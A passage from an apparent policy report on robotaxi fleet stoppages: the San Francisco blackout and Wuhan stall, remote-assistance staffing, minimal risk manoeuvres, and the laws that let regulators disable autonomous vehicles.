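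He then applied the method to Boston, using phone records of rush-hour trips. Nearly 80 per cent of the quickest routes passed through 5 per cent of the intersections. When he blocked the most important intersections, stopped vehicles filled half of the city's road capacity within two to four hours. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that the blockages are in the worst possible places, nobody tows anything away, rush hour never ends, and drivers whose quickest route is blocked join the jam instead of looking for another.

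Two more recent simulations use methods that could improve on this, but neither tests the Manhattan threshold. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) blocks lanes with stopped vehicles on a small grid and on a network modelled on the German city of Ingolstadt, and its simulated drivers can learn of an incident and reroute. It examines how traffic lights should respond to an incident, not how many stopped cars a city's traffic can tolerate. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Silwal, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulates false messages sent to single cars and platoons rather than a mass stop.

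Vivek and Yanni's group suggested dividing connected cars among separate networks. With 20 networks, each serving 5 per cent of the cars, a hack of any one would have less than a 10 per cent chance of splitting the city. Separate networks would limit the damage from a hack, but they would not protect against a fault in a decision model that all the cars run.

### The person in the driver's seat

*Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024), a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, reports four studies of minimal risk manoeuvres (MRMs) on motorways. The studies cover cars with a steering wheel and a licensed driver, who may be reading or eating while the car drives. In such a car, the MRM is safe only if the driver does not interfere with it.

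In the first study, 49 people watched video clips of a car stopping or changing lanes. They preferred a lane change to a stop, and a change to the left over one to the right. When the car was in the right-hand lane, only about 12 per cent chose to have it stop there, although that is one of the standard manoeuvres.

The second study put 56 people in a moving simulator. The car announced that it would stop, either in its lane or on the shoulder. It needed no help, but about 64 per cent of the participants intervened in at least one of two such stops, on average six seconds after the announcement. Most of them steered left to overtake the obstacle, and four of these crashed because they did not notice traffic approaching from behind.

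Karakaya had expected blocking the driver's controls to make this safer. For half of the participants, the pedals did nothing and the steering wheel resisted strongly but could still be forced. These participants intervened about as often as the other group and had more accidents and near misses, because they could swerve but couldn't brake or accelerate. He concluded that a car should disconnect all three controls or none.

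Advice worked better than resistance. In a third study, 36 people used a simulator with a display projected onto the road ahead. One version showed the car's planned path, and the other also recommended what the driver should do. About 73 per cent took over at least once with either version. But when the lane to the left was occupied, the share who tried to overtake there fell from 70 to 21 per cent with the recommendation.

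In both simulator studies, most drivers who had stopped then pulled into the middle lane at low speed, although they could have passed the obstacle on the shoulder. A system that stops the car safely may therefore only postpone the danger.

People may behave differently in city traffic. Karakaya cites an urban simulator study by Feierle and colleagues in which the car braked very hard at the last moment and no participant intervened. They had less than a second's notice, though, so they may not have had time to intervene.

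### The driver behind

For the fourth study, Karakaya had 35 people in ordinary cars follow an automated one. It drove 40 metres ahead at 80 km/h, then reacted to a broken-down vehicle by stopping in its lane, stopping on the shoulder or swerving left. The swerve imitated what occupants had done in the earlier experiments.

Each participant had first braked and swerved in an easy and an urgent situation. Karakaya used the accelerations from these manoeuvres to grade the person's later reactions on an individual scale from "uncritical" to "critical". He also calculated the time left before a collision, allowing for both vehicles' acceleration, and counted anything under 1.6 seconds as dangerous.

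| Automated car's manoeuvre | Drivers behind it | "Critical" or "rather critical" reactions | Under 1.6 seconds from a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in its lane | 34 | 21 | 24 |
| Stop on the shoulder | 30 | 11 | 10 |
| Swerve left | 31 | 14 | 16 |

Reaction times were similar in all three cases, around 1.4 seconds, so the in-lane stop was worse because it left drivers less room, not because they noticed it later. Most pulled out to the left rather than stopping behind the car. Yet when Karakaya asked them afterwards which situations had been dangerous, they named the in-lane stop least often and the swerve most often.

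Participants also met the automated car while driving in the lane to its left. From there, too, a stop on the shoulder was the easiest to handle. Karakaya again ranks the in-lane stop last, but the figures support this ranking less clearly. The swerve led to nine "rather critical" reactions and the in-lane stop to one, although the only collision the study counted followed an in-lane stop.

People may take gaps in a simulator that they would refuse on a real motorway, because nobody can be hurt. Karakaya's participants also had German licences and an average age below 30, and they drove in daylight and good weather with little traffic. The comparison between manoeuvres is more trustworthy than the percentages, because the same people faced each manoeuvre under the same conditions. Even so, it is weak evidence about a taxi passenger in the back seat or a street with fifty stopped cars.

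### Remote staff

When a car with no driver on board stops, a remote operator may have to work out why. According to the experts in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the operator waits while the car drives itself. When a notification arrives, the operator connects to the car and assesses the scene before sending any instructions.

Remote staff take longer to assess the situation than someone looking through the windscreen. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) divides the assessment into noticing what is there, understanding how it fits together and predicting what will happen next. Remote staff must do this through cameras and a delayed connection, and the study cites earlier work in which people watching by video were poor at orienting themselves and identifying objects.

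Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, had 23 people guide automated vehicles past road works in three different ways, with up to four requests at once. That is a reasonable test of an interface on a busy day, but a fault across a fleet could produce hundreds of requests at once.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, shows that a remote workforce sized for separate requests could not cope if many cars needed help at once. He assumed that an automated car needs help once in 397 hours of driving, the rate at which Waymo's system disengaged in California in 2018, and that each case takes five minutes. All driving in the United States would then require 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, according to the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston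 alone at any moment, so the whole country's operators could not serve them if they all needed help together.

Standard queueing formulas assume that requests arrive independently. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) develops a version for remote assistance in which requests arrive in batches. Each batch comes from one car that sends several possible future situations to different staff at once, so the model covers a burst of requests from a single vehicle but not a fleet-wide failure.

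### A queue that feeds itself

In an invented example, a company has 800 cars in service and 20 remote staff, who take 30 seconds to give each answer. The team can give at most 20 × 120 = 2,400 answers an hour.

On a normal day, each car requests help once an hour. That makes 800 requests an hour, a third of the team's capacity, and by the Erlang C formula only about one request in 40,000 has to wait. A manager might reasonably conclude from these figures that the team was too big.

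Suppose that an event like the San Francisco blackout, which set off a surge of requests to Waymo, makes every car request help. Each car sends another request six minutes after its last one is answered. If no car had to wait, the fleet would send almost 7,400 requests an hour, about three times the 2,400 the team can handle. A queue forms and grows until so many cars are stopped and waiting that the fleet sends only 2,400 requests an hour.

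At that point each car gets one answer every 800 ÷ 2,400 hours, or 20 minutes. It drives for six of those minutes, so the mean wait, including the answer itself, is

800 ÷ 2,400 − 0.1 = 0.233 hours, or 14 minutes.

The number of stationary cars is 2,400 × 0.233 = 560. The staff are working at full capacity, and 70 per cent of the fleet is stationary.

| Cars in service | Staff | Time per answer | Mean wait | Cars standing still |
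|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 20 | 30 seconds | 14 minutes | 560 |
| 800 | 40 | 30 seconds | 4 minutes | 320 |
| 400 | 20 | 30 seconds | 4 minutes | 160 |
| 800 | 20 | 5 minutes | 3 hours 14 minutes | 776 |

Halving the fleet shortens the wait as much as doubling the staff, and it leaves half as many cars in the way. It's also easier to do at short notice, as long as the cars can still drive themselves somewhere suitable. The last row uses Goodall's five minutes per case, and at that pace the team could not keep up even on the normal day. The result therefore depends most on how long a person takes to understand a stopped car's situation.

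In the Manhattan model, 560 stationary cars would be far too few to split the city. But the queue calculation doesn't model the streets, and assumes that every answer gets a car moving for another six minutes. A car stuck behind another stalled taxi may have nowhere to go and immediately send another request. The calculation also treats all requests alike, whereas staff could first answer the request from a car blocking a fire station, if they could identify it.

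## Robotaxi fleets that stopped on public roads

Large numbers of driverless taxis have stopped by accident, though no city has switched them off as an experiment. Waymo's cars held up traffic across San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025. On 31 March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Nobody ordered either stop, so they are imperfect evidence about a deliberate shutdown, but they show where the cars came to rest and how much work it took to move them.

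Smaller stalls had already happened in San Francisco. *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive*, citing WIRED, reports that driverless taxis belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost contact with the company's servers at least four times in 2022, from May onwards. Nearly 60 cars lost contact on 28 June. With nobody at the wheel, they were stuck for long periods.

California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides in driverless cars, let Waymo run a commercial service with no limit on area, hours or fleet size, and did not require it to report how often its cars obstructed streets. City agencies wanted that information. SFMTA, which runs San Francisco's buses and manages its streets, and two other city bodies asked for a rehearing, citing a "large number of street interference incidents". The commission has since required companies to report stops of two minutes or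 more, although Waymo claims confidentiality for its quarterly figures.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E caused the December power cut. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the city, were without electricity at one point. Traffic lights went dark at major junctions.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it may go, and waits for the answer. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that the remote staff fell behind. Some cars waited at the junctions, adding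 to the congestion. The backlog may have been self-reinforcing, as in the queue calculation above, because a car that got its answer could soon reach another dark light and might send another request.

Most of the detail comes from two filings to the commission. Waymo (2026) first claimed that its figures on stops were confidential, then answered the commission's questions on 30 January. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) followed two weeks later and drew on the records of the city's emergency services.

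According to Waymo, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both count these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

The count of stops only roughly measures the trouble at dark traffic lights, because it includes cars that waited at a congested merge or behind another stationary vehicle. Even if every stop had happened at a dark light, the cars would have made more than four crossings for each stop. One car stopping that often might be a tolerable nuisance, but a fleet of hundreds blocked streets.

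Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but a car that blocked a junction for two minutes counts the same in this figure as one that blocked it for half an hour. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

The company and the city also disagree about when the trouble began. Waymo said in its filing that the first hours went largely smoothly and that requests surged at about 5 pm. But firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it to make room for other crews. Emergency dispatchers were calling the company's hotline from about 3 pm. Both accounts may be accurate, since a manager watching fleet-wide averages can miss a single blocked street.

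The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm, after PG&E's estimates for restoring power proved too optimistic. Waymo had begun calling some cars back at about 3 pm because its own facilities had also lost power. An operator that plans to withdraw its fleet to a depot therefore needs to know that the depot still works.

Waymo's cars were still on the streets after the suspension, and reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm. Waymo did not immediately cancel trips in progress, because its procedure is to get riders to their destinations. It directed its cars to park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. Cars returning from the blacked-out area still had to get through its jammed streets.

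SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if their system handles each car separately.

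The true number of incidents was probably higher, because city staff had more urgent work than filing reports. But the power cut alone would have caused bad traffic, and SFMTA accepts that it cannot cleanly separate that effect from the effect of the stopped robotaxis.

### Ambulances, fire engines and buses

The emergency services were already busy that day. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58 per cent above its average, and emergency operators took about 40 per cent more calls than usual. Most of the emergency calls were unrelated to driverless cars.

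In the most serious delay in the city's records, a disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm for an address near Natoma and Seventh Streets. Staff called the company at 5:28 pm to have the car moved and again at 5:55 pm to ask when its crew would arrive. The ambulance reached the address 40 minutes late.

At 5:32 pm firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another crew on the way. The city had messaged driverless car companies to avoid the area as soon as it dispatched the firefighters, and again five minutes later. At 5:53 pm a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo about the car blocking the avenue.

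Stationary Waymo cars also blocked public transport in seven of the 42 incidents, and one vehicle lost 41 minutes.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, spending a total of two hours and 36 minutes on them. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company's executives and got through almost immediately. He had also stepped in in June 2025, when dispatchers had called the hotline five times without an effective response.

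A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders moved a car twice. SFMTA documented at least four cases in which responders moved cars and thinks the real number was higher. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic, so not every retrieval cleared a blocked street.

Moving a stopped robotaxi can take a firefighter several attempts, which takes time away from the emergency. The firefighter first tries hand signals, then speaks to the company through the car's outside speaker. If the remote staff cannot reposition the car, they may release it so that the firefighter can move it.

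### The hearing and the software change

On 2 March 2026 a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo about the blackout. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, objected that her colleagues were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the company. Waymo's representatives apologised for the disruption and, according to SFCTA, agreed that the current arrangement relied too much on first responders to remove cars.

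KQED reported that Waymo employed about 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars. SFCTA, however, lists the ratio of remote staff to cars among the details that Waymo declined to give. Neither account gives the number of assistants working on the evening of the blackout, which would be more useful.

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the dispatcher's wait with the 30 seconds that state law would allow from July. The fire and emergency departments wanted their messages about closed areas to go straight into Waymo's software. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response, would not commit to this at the hearing, although California now requires companies to obey such emergency geofencing.

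Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts. Staff can mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests for remote checks at dark traffic lights, and an alert warns the company when these requests spike. Fewer requests mean shorter queues, but also fewer human checks on whether a car should cross. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually cross without help, though the figure does not separate out crossings that a remote assistant approved.

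These changes give cars information about dark traffic lights, but mass stalls can have other causes. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, and several ran out of charge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026).

### Wuhan's ring roads

Wuhan's traffic police began receiving calls at about 8:57 pm on 31 March about Apollo Go cars that had stopped on main roads and elevated highways. The cars' hazard lights were flashing, and other drivers were steering round them. In a statement early the next day, the police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause and said that no one was injured, all passengers had got out safely and the investigation was continuing, according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang,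 2026). Most of the other details come from passengers, videos and outside experts.

The number of Baidu robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan is uncertain, but about 100 is the best-supported figure. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* attributes "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a video, while AP (2026) attributes "more than 100" to the police statement. Zhang's summary of that statement mentions only "multiple" vehicles. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site iFeng, gives a range of 80 to 100, and Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* reports hundreds.

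Those cars may have been only a small part of the fleet. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the number of Apollo Go cars in Wuhan at more than 1,000, whereas AP reports hundreds. Until Baidu explains the fault, outsiders cannot tell why it affected those cars and not the rest.

The cars did not pull over. Some stopped in the fast lane of an expressway, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026). Tech Brew also reports some collisions, and *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending robotaxis. The iFeng article describes several such crashes. None of the press accounts of the police statement mentions collisions, but several minor ones would be consistent with the official report of no injuries and with Karakaya's simulator results on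 cars that stop in their lane.

According to most accounts, passengers could open the doors. The officer in the video said so, and added that some people stayed inside because of the traffic and called the police. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that some passengers could not open the doors, but it appeared on a website that collects curiosities, and the officer is the better source.

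FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes a passenger whose car turned a corner and stopped. A message on the screen said staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an employee within seconds. The employee blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger opened the door and walked away.

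Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the system cut off each call. He called the customer hotline more than 20 times before getting an answer, and the rescue crew was still slow to arrive (凤凰网科技, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026). A customer service representative told City News Service that they knew of no widespread fault and could investigate only if given a vehicle number (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*).

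Lu Guanggu, whom Wang interviewed, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped abruptly. Customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car said a "network issue" was the cause. He could have opened the door but did not want to step out among fast-moving cars. His journey, normally 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. The company offered him free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each, which he considered inadequate.

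### What may have stopped the cars in Wuhan

The usual press explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback that made them stop where they were. 凤凰网科技 states this as fact. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang only that a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at once.

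Simultaneous stops point to a cause the cars shared. It could be a failed cloud link, a faulty update or a fault in the decision model, and the timing alone does not show which. The messages about a network fault support the cloud link explanation, though customer service staff and automated announcements may only have been repeating an early guess.

According to Lu, his car left the main carriageway after the emergency call system responded. If he is right, the car could still drive and had somewhere to go, so its driving software had probably not broken down completely. It may have been waiting for permission or instructions. We cannot tell from one passenger's recollection whether the same was true of the other cars.

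By 5 September 2026 Baidu had not published the cause of the stoppage or the details of its repairs, according to FintecDaily. The city's transport bureau had promised on 2 April to make its findings public. Apollo Go had already returned to parts of Wuhan after a halt of about four months. In August it updated the notice that passengers accept when they order a ride. The notice now lists network failures and lost communications among the known risks. China has also drafted a standard that would require cars to handle lost communications by themselves.

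### How the two stops compare

| | San Francisco, December 2025 | Wuhan, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Dark traffic lights caused more requests than remote staff could answer promptly | "System failure", according to police; a lost cloud link, according to press accounts |
| Scale | 1,593 stops among 829 cars | About 100 cars |
| Could the cars clear the road? | Yes, after over 96 per cent of stops, though many needed a remote answer first | Many could not; at least one pulled aside after an emergency call |
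| Who dealt with the rest? | Waymo's roadside staff, tow trucks and first responders | Police and Apollo Go staff |
| How did passengers get out? | They could leave when they chose; Waymo advised them to stay belted | Most accounts say the doors opened, but some people waited for police |

If the press explanation is right, the Wuhan stoppage looks more like the Cruise stalls of 2022 than the San Francisco blackout. A Cruise car that lost contact with its servers could not move, even on a clear road. Waymo's cars in the blackout were still in contact with the company but had to queue for help from remote staff. More staff would have shortened that queue, but they would be of little use to a car they couldn't reach.

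The information about passengers is uneven too. California's commission asked Waymo whether anyone had been inside the stopped cars. Waymo described its general procedure, in which support staff contact riders when the car detects an interrupted trip, but gave no number. Many passengers' accounts are available from Wuhan, but they probably overrepresent long waits, because people who waited two hours on a ring road are more likely to talk to a reporter than people who got out after five minutes.

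The disruption in both cities was local, as one would expect from the Manhattan model for so few cars, but a single blockage in San Francisco held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

### If somebody had ordered the stop

If a lost connection did make the Wuhan cars stop in their lanes, a remote command that disables a fleet just by cutting its connection could also leave cars stopped in their lanes. The command would instead have to start a minimal risk manoeuvre that each car can complete without the connection and, if the decision model is at fault, without that model.

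San Francisco gives a rough idea of how many cars might need towing. Waymo's cars kept their decision models and drove away from all but about 64 of the stops. If the company had disabled the model in every car that entered the area, people might have had to retrieve as many as 829 cars, about thirteen times as many. This is an upper limit, because the 829 were not all on the road at the same time and some would already have parked.

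With a day's notice, the operator could reduce the disruption by warning the fire department, hiring tow trucks and waiting until the early morning, when few cars carry passengers. A planned shutdown might cause much less trouble than either accident. But a regulator who has just learned of a dangerous fault may be unable to wait, and an emergency order would give the city little more warning than Wuhan had.

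San Francisco's figures could overstate or understate the harm of disabling a fleet. The power cut had already jammed the streets and increased the demand for ambulances, so each stationary car did more harm than it would on a normal evening. But most of the cars could still drive, which would not be true if somebody had switched off their models. The Wuhan stoppage is easier to interpret because no power cut had disrupted the rest of the city, but it provides little data because neither the cause nor a record of how long each car stood still has been published.

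SFMTA wants the state to make companies disclose the number, duration and location of their cars' stops to local authorities. Researchers could use these figures to check simulations like the Manhattan model against a real event. The agency also wants companies to rehearse emergencies with the city, including on the road if a public agency requests it. A rehearsal with a few dozen empty cars could show how quickly crews can clear a street when the cars cannot drive themselves away.

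## Rules on who may order a system disabled

No authority ordered the cars to stop in San Francisco or Wuhan. When someone does want to order a stop, the law determines who may do so, how much of the system the order covers and what the company must do before the cars return. Governments usually divide these powers, so a dispatcher may be able to clear a street but not suspend a permit. A regulator with the power to take a whole fleet off the road may have no quick way to stop one car.

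### California's permits

California approved its current autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some of them in, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company needs a deployment permit to run driverless cars outside a testing programme. The permit lasts until the company surrenders it or the DMV suspends or revokes it.

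The department can restrict a permit instead of suspending it, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. In 2023, under earlier rules, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

The department can suspend a permit without the usual 30 days' notice on several grounds, including an imminent hazard. It can also do so if the company has misrepresented safety information or deployed functions that it left out of its application, even if no one has shown that its cars are dangerous.

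One clause in the California DMV's deployment rules appears to contain a drafting error. It lets the department impose immediate restrictions when a manufacturer's "testing" poses an imminent hazard, but the rules define deployment as operation outside testing. The department does not have to rely on this clause, because another section covers hazards from deployment.

If an order affects privately owned cars, the company must tell the owners that the department has suspended or restricted its permit, and why. Buyers should already know this could happen, because before they use the system, the company must explain that the system depends on a valid permit.

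A manufacturer must sometimes disable a driving system without being ordered to. Once it has validated and released a required safety or map update, it must keep the automated driving system (ADS) of a privately owned car from operating on public roads until the car has the update. The owner can still drive the car manually if it has a steering wheel and pedals.

To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem. Before lifting a suspension, the department must verify that the company has described its remedy and be satisfied that the remedy is adequate. The provision does not require a road test or a review by outside experts. The same wording covers revocation, so a company may be able to regain a revoked permit.

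AB 1777, a 2024 state law, also bars the department from reinstating a permit unless the company certifies that it meets the law's requirements for emergency telephone lines, voice links and access to manual controls. A company that has repaired its software could therefore stay suspended if it has too few people to answer its emergency line.

A company that receives 30 days' notice can request a hearing within ten days and have it before the order takes effect. After an immediate order, the company has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The cars stay off the road in the meantime. The department itself hears these challenges to its own orders, through its director or an official the director chooses from its staff.

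### Emergency officials and the two-minute rule

California's AB 1777 became law on 27 September 2024, according to CalMatters, and its emergency provisions take effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and they don't need the motor vehicle department's permission to do so.

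The official identifies the place by address, junction or coordinates and states how long the order will last. The order must respond to a sudden, unexpected event that calls for immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. A burning substation would qualify, but a street festival planned months ahead probably would not. When an official asks to start using the messaging system, the company has 30 business days to supply the information needed to send and answer these messages.

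The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet, but the cars don't have to clear the area in that time. The California DMV's announcement was stricter, stating that cars already inside must exit and no others may enter. But the department's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it changed its draft definition of an avoidance area after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law. The final definition requires the company to issue the direction.

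A company that instructs its cars after 90 seconds has met the deadline, even if the cars then sit in traffic for twenty minutes, as could easily happen in a blackout like San Francisco's. The department has said it may restrict or suspend a company whose cars violate a restricted area, depending on the circumstances, so the company still has a reason to get them out.

An official can call the company's remote staff to stop or move a single car. If the car has an override that someone at the scene can use, police and firefighters must have access to it. An order to avoid an area expires after its stated duration unless an official extends it. AB 1777 sets no procedure for putting an immobilised car back into service.

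California has since passed another law, SB 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The law followed a July letter in which the federal road safety agency told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

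Companies will have to provide technicians who can deal with a stopped car on site. During a system-wide failure, they must also tell local authorities the location and condition of their vehicles. In June, the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) analysed an earlier version, which also contained requirements for manual override systems.

The new law adds local penalties for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes during an emergency, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. When the 30 minutes begin may matter a good deal. During the San Francisco blackout, city staff called Waymo about the car blocking an ambulance, and 27 minutes after their first call they were still asking when a crew would arrive.

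### Why a notice of noncompliance is not a traffic ticket

ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* uses the word "citations" for the notices that California police issue to driverless car companies, and the department's own announcement says officers can "cite" companies. The word suggests a ticket, which accuses a driver of an offence and usually leads to a fine unless the driver successfully contests it.

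The notice goes to the manufacturer. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers or gives it to a manufacturer's representative who comes to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the manufacturer and the department within 72 hours. The manufacturer has 72 hours from receipt to report the notice to the department, or 24 hours if the officer requests priority review because the driving appeared dangerous.

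The company's deadline is therefore for reporting the notice, not for paying a fine or entering a plea. The law that creates the notice, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, sets no fine. The notice does not take the vehicle off the road or create a presumption that it is unsafe, and the company can dispute what happened.

According to Land Line, critics complained that AB 1777 did not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one. The department's regulations partly fill that gap. After a notice, the department can demand sensor data, video, the software version and a list of similar incidents. It can suspend the company's permit for failing to answer in time or for breaking any deployment rule, including the duty to report the notice. It can also restrict or suspend the permit if the evidence points to an unreasonable risk.

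This arrangement suits a fleet whose cars share a decision model. If officers in five cities report different cars for the same illegal turn, the likely cause is one fault, and a single order can cover every car that has it. A fine for each turn might cost a large company very little. But the arrangement works only if the department notices the pattern and acts on it.

### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

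Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company called the authorised self-driving entity answerable for how a car drives itself. This may be the carmaker or the software developer, regardless of who owns the car. If a journey has no responsible person on board, a licensed operator oversees it. The same company might hold both roles, but the Act separates them. The entity would answer for bad driving at junctions, while the operator could answer for failing to deal with a breakdown.

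To be authorised, a vehicle must pass the self-driving test, which requires that it can travel autonomously both safely and legally. It must keep meeting that standard, and the transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if it does not.

Milder measures include compliance notices, which require a company to correct a breach, and redress notices, which require it to make amends to the people affected. The transport secretary can also fine the company. In these respects the British scheme goes further than California's notice of noncompliance, because a car's breach of traffic law can lead to a penalty for the company responsible for its driving.

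An authorisation concerns vehicles and the features that drive them, so suspending it need not immobilise the car. A person could still drive a car with ordinary controls. A suspended authorisation can resume, but after a withdrawal the company needs a new one.

Little of this enforcement scheme operates yet. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and in June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. It planned to make permits for pilot passenger services available from spring 2026. These permits have their own conditions, and an authority can suspend or withdraw them before the rest of the Act takes effect.

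### Germany's technical supervisor

In Germany, regulators and technical supervisors both have the power to switch off a driverless car. Since July 2021, the Road Traffic Act has required a technical supervisor for cars with an autonomous driving function. The supervisor must be a natural person, usually works remotely and must be able to deactivate the function at any time. If the car signals that deactivation is necessary, the supervisor must deactivate the function without delay.

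Deactivation leaves the car's power on, and the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition (MRC), which German law defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. It must do the same if its radio link to the supervisor breaks.

The supervisor has less power to make a car move than to stop it. The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor requests and reject it if it would endanger people. Both safeguards reduce the harm from a mistaken command.

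A supervisor can disable only one car at a time. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and an authority under state law approves the area where it may operate. Revoking either approval affects more cars, but it requires an administrative decision.

### European and international vehicle approval

The European Union approves a type of vehicle before companies can sell it or put it into service. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, in force since September 2022, sets requirements for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the vehicle should come to rest in the safest place possible and normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, a rate that stops it from 50 km/h in about 24 metres. It may brake harder after a severe failure.

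No official has to order this manoeuvre. Before the car leaves its minimal risk condition (MRC), its own checks or an operator must confirm that the cause has gone. This requirement applies to one car's return to traffic, and meeting it would not lift a recall of the whole type.

The general vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, has governed recalls since September 2020. National authorities can require a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall vehicles that pose a serious risk or break the rules. The European Commission can order measures across the Union and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle. These orders apply to an approved vehicle type, so they can affect thousands of cars with the same defect, including privately owned ones.

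Many countries base their vehicle approvals on United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves but still have a driver available. If such a car stops after a minimum risk manoeuvre, it may not move off again without manual input. This condition would make no sense for a driverless taxi, which has nobody in the driver's seat to give that input.

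The UN's working party on automated vehicles agreed a draft regulation for a wider range of driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to its parent forum for a vote in June. Under the agreement that governs these regulations, countries have six months to object after they are notified, so the rule could not take effect before about the start of 2027. It would set approval requirements, but national authorities would still decide whether to take a vehicle off the road.

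### China's draft rule on lost connections

By June 2026, China had drafted a mandatory national standard that addresses the failure suspected in Wuhan. It would require cars to keep themselves safe under local control if communication or remote help fails. Manufacturers could no longer build cars that need a working connection to stop safely.

This requirement applies to the car's design. It does not specify which official may order a fleet to stop, or whether a company must publish the cause of a failure before it resumes service. The standard was still a draft, so manufacturers did not yet have to comply.

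### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains broader powers to disable systems, but most of the Act does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. Instead, lawmakers must take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write future vehicle rules. A regulator who wants to stop a driverless taxi in the EU must therefore look first to vehicle law.

For systems that the Act covers, a recall aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use, while a withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Withdrawing it would stop new customers from getting it, but employers who already had it could keep using it until a recall disabled their copies.

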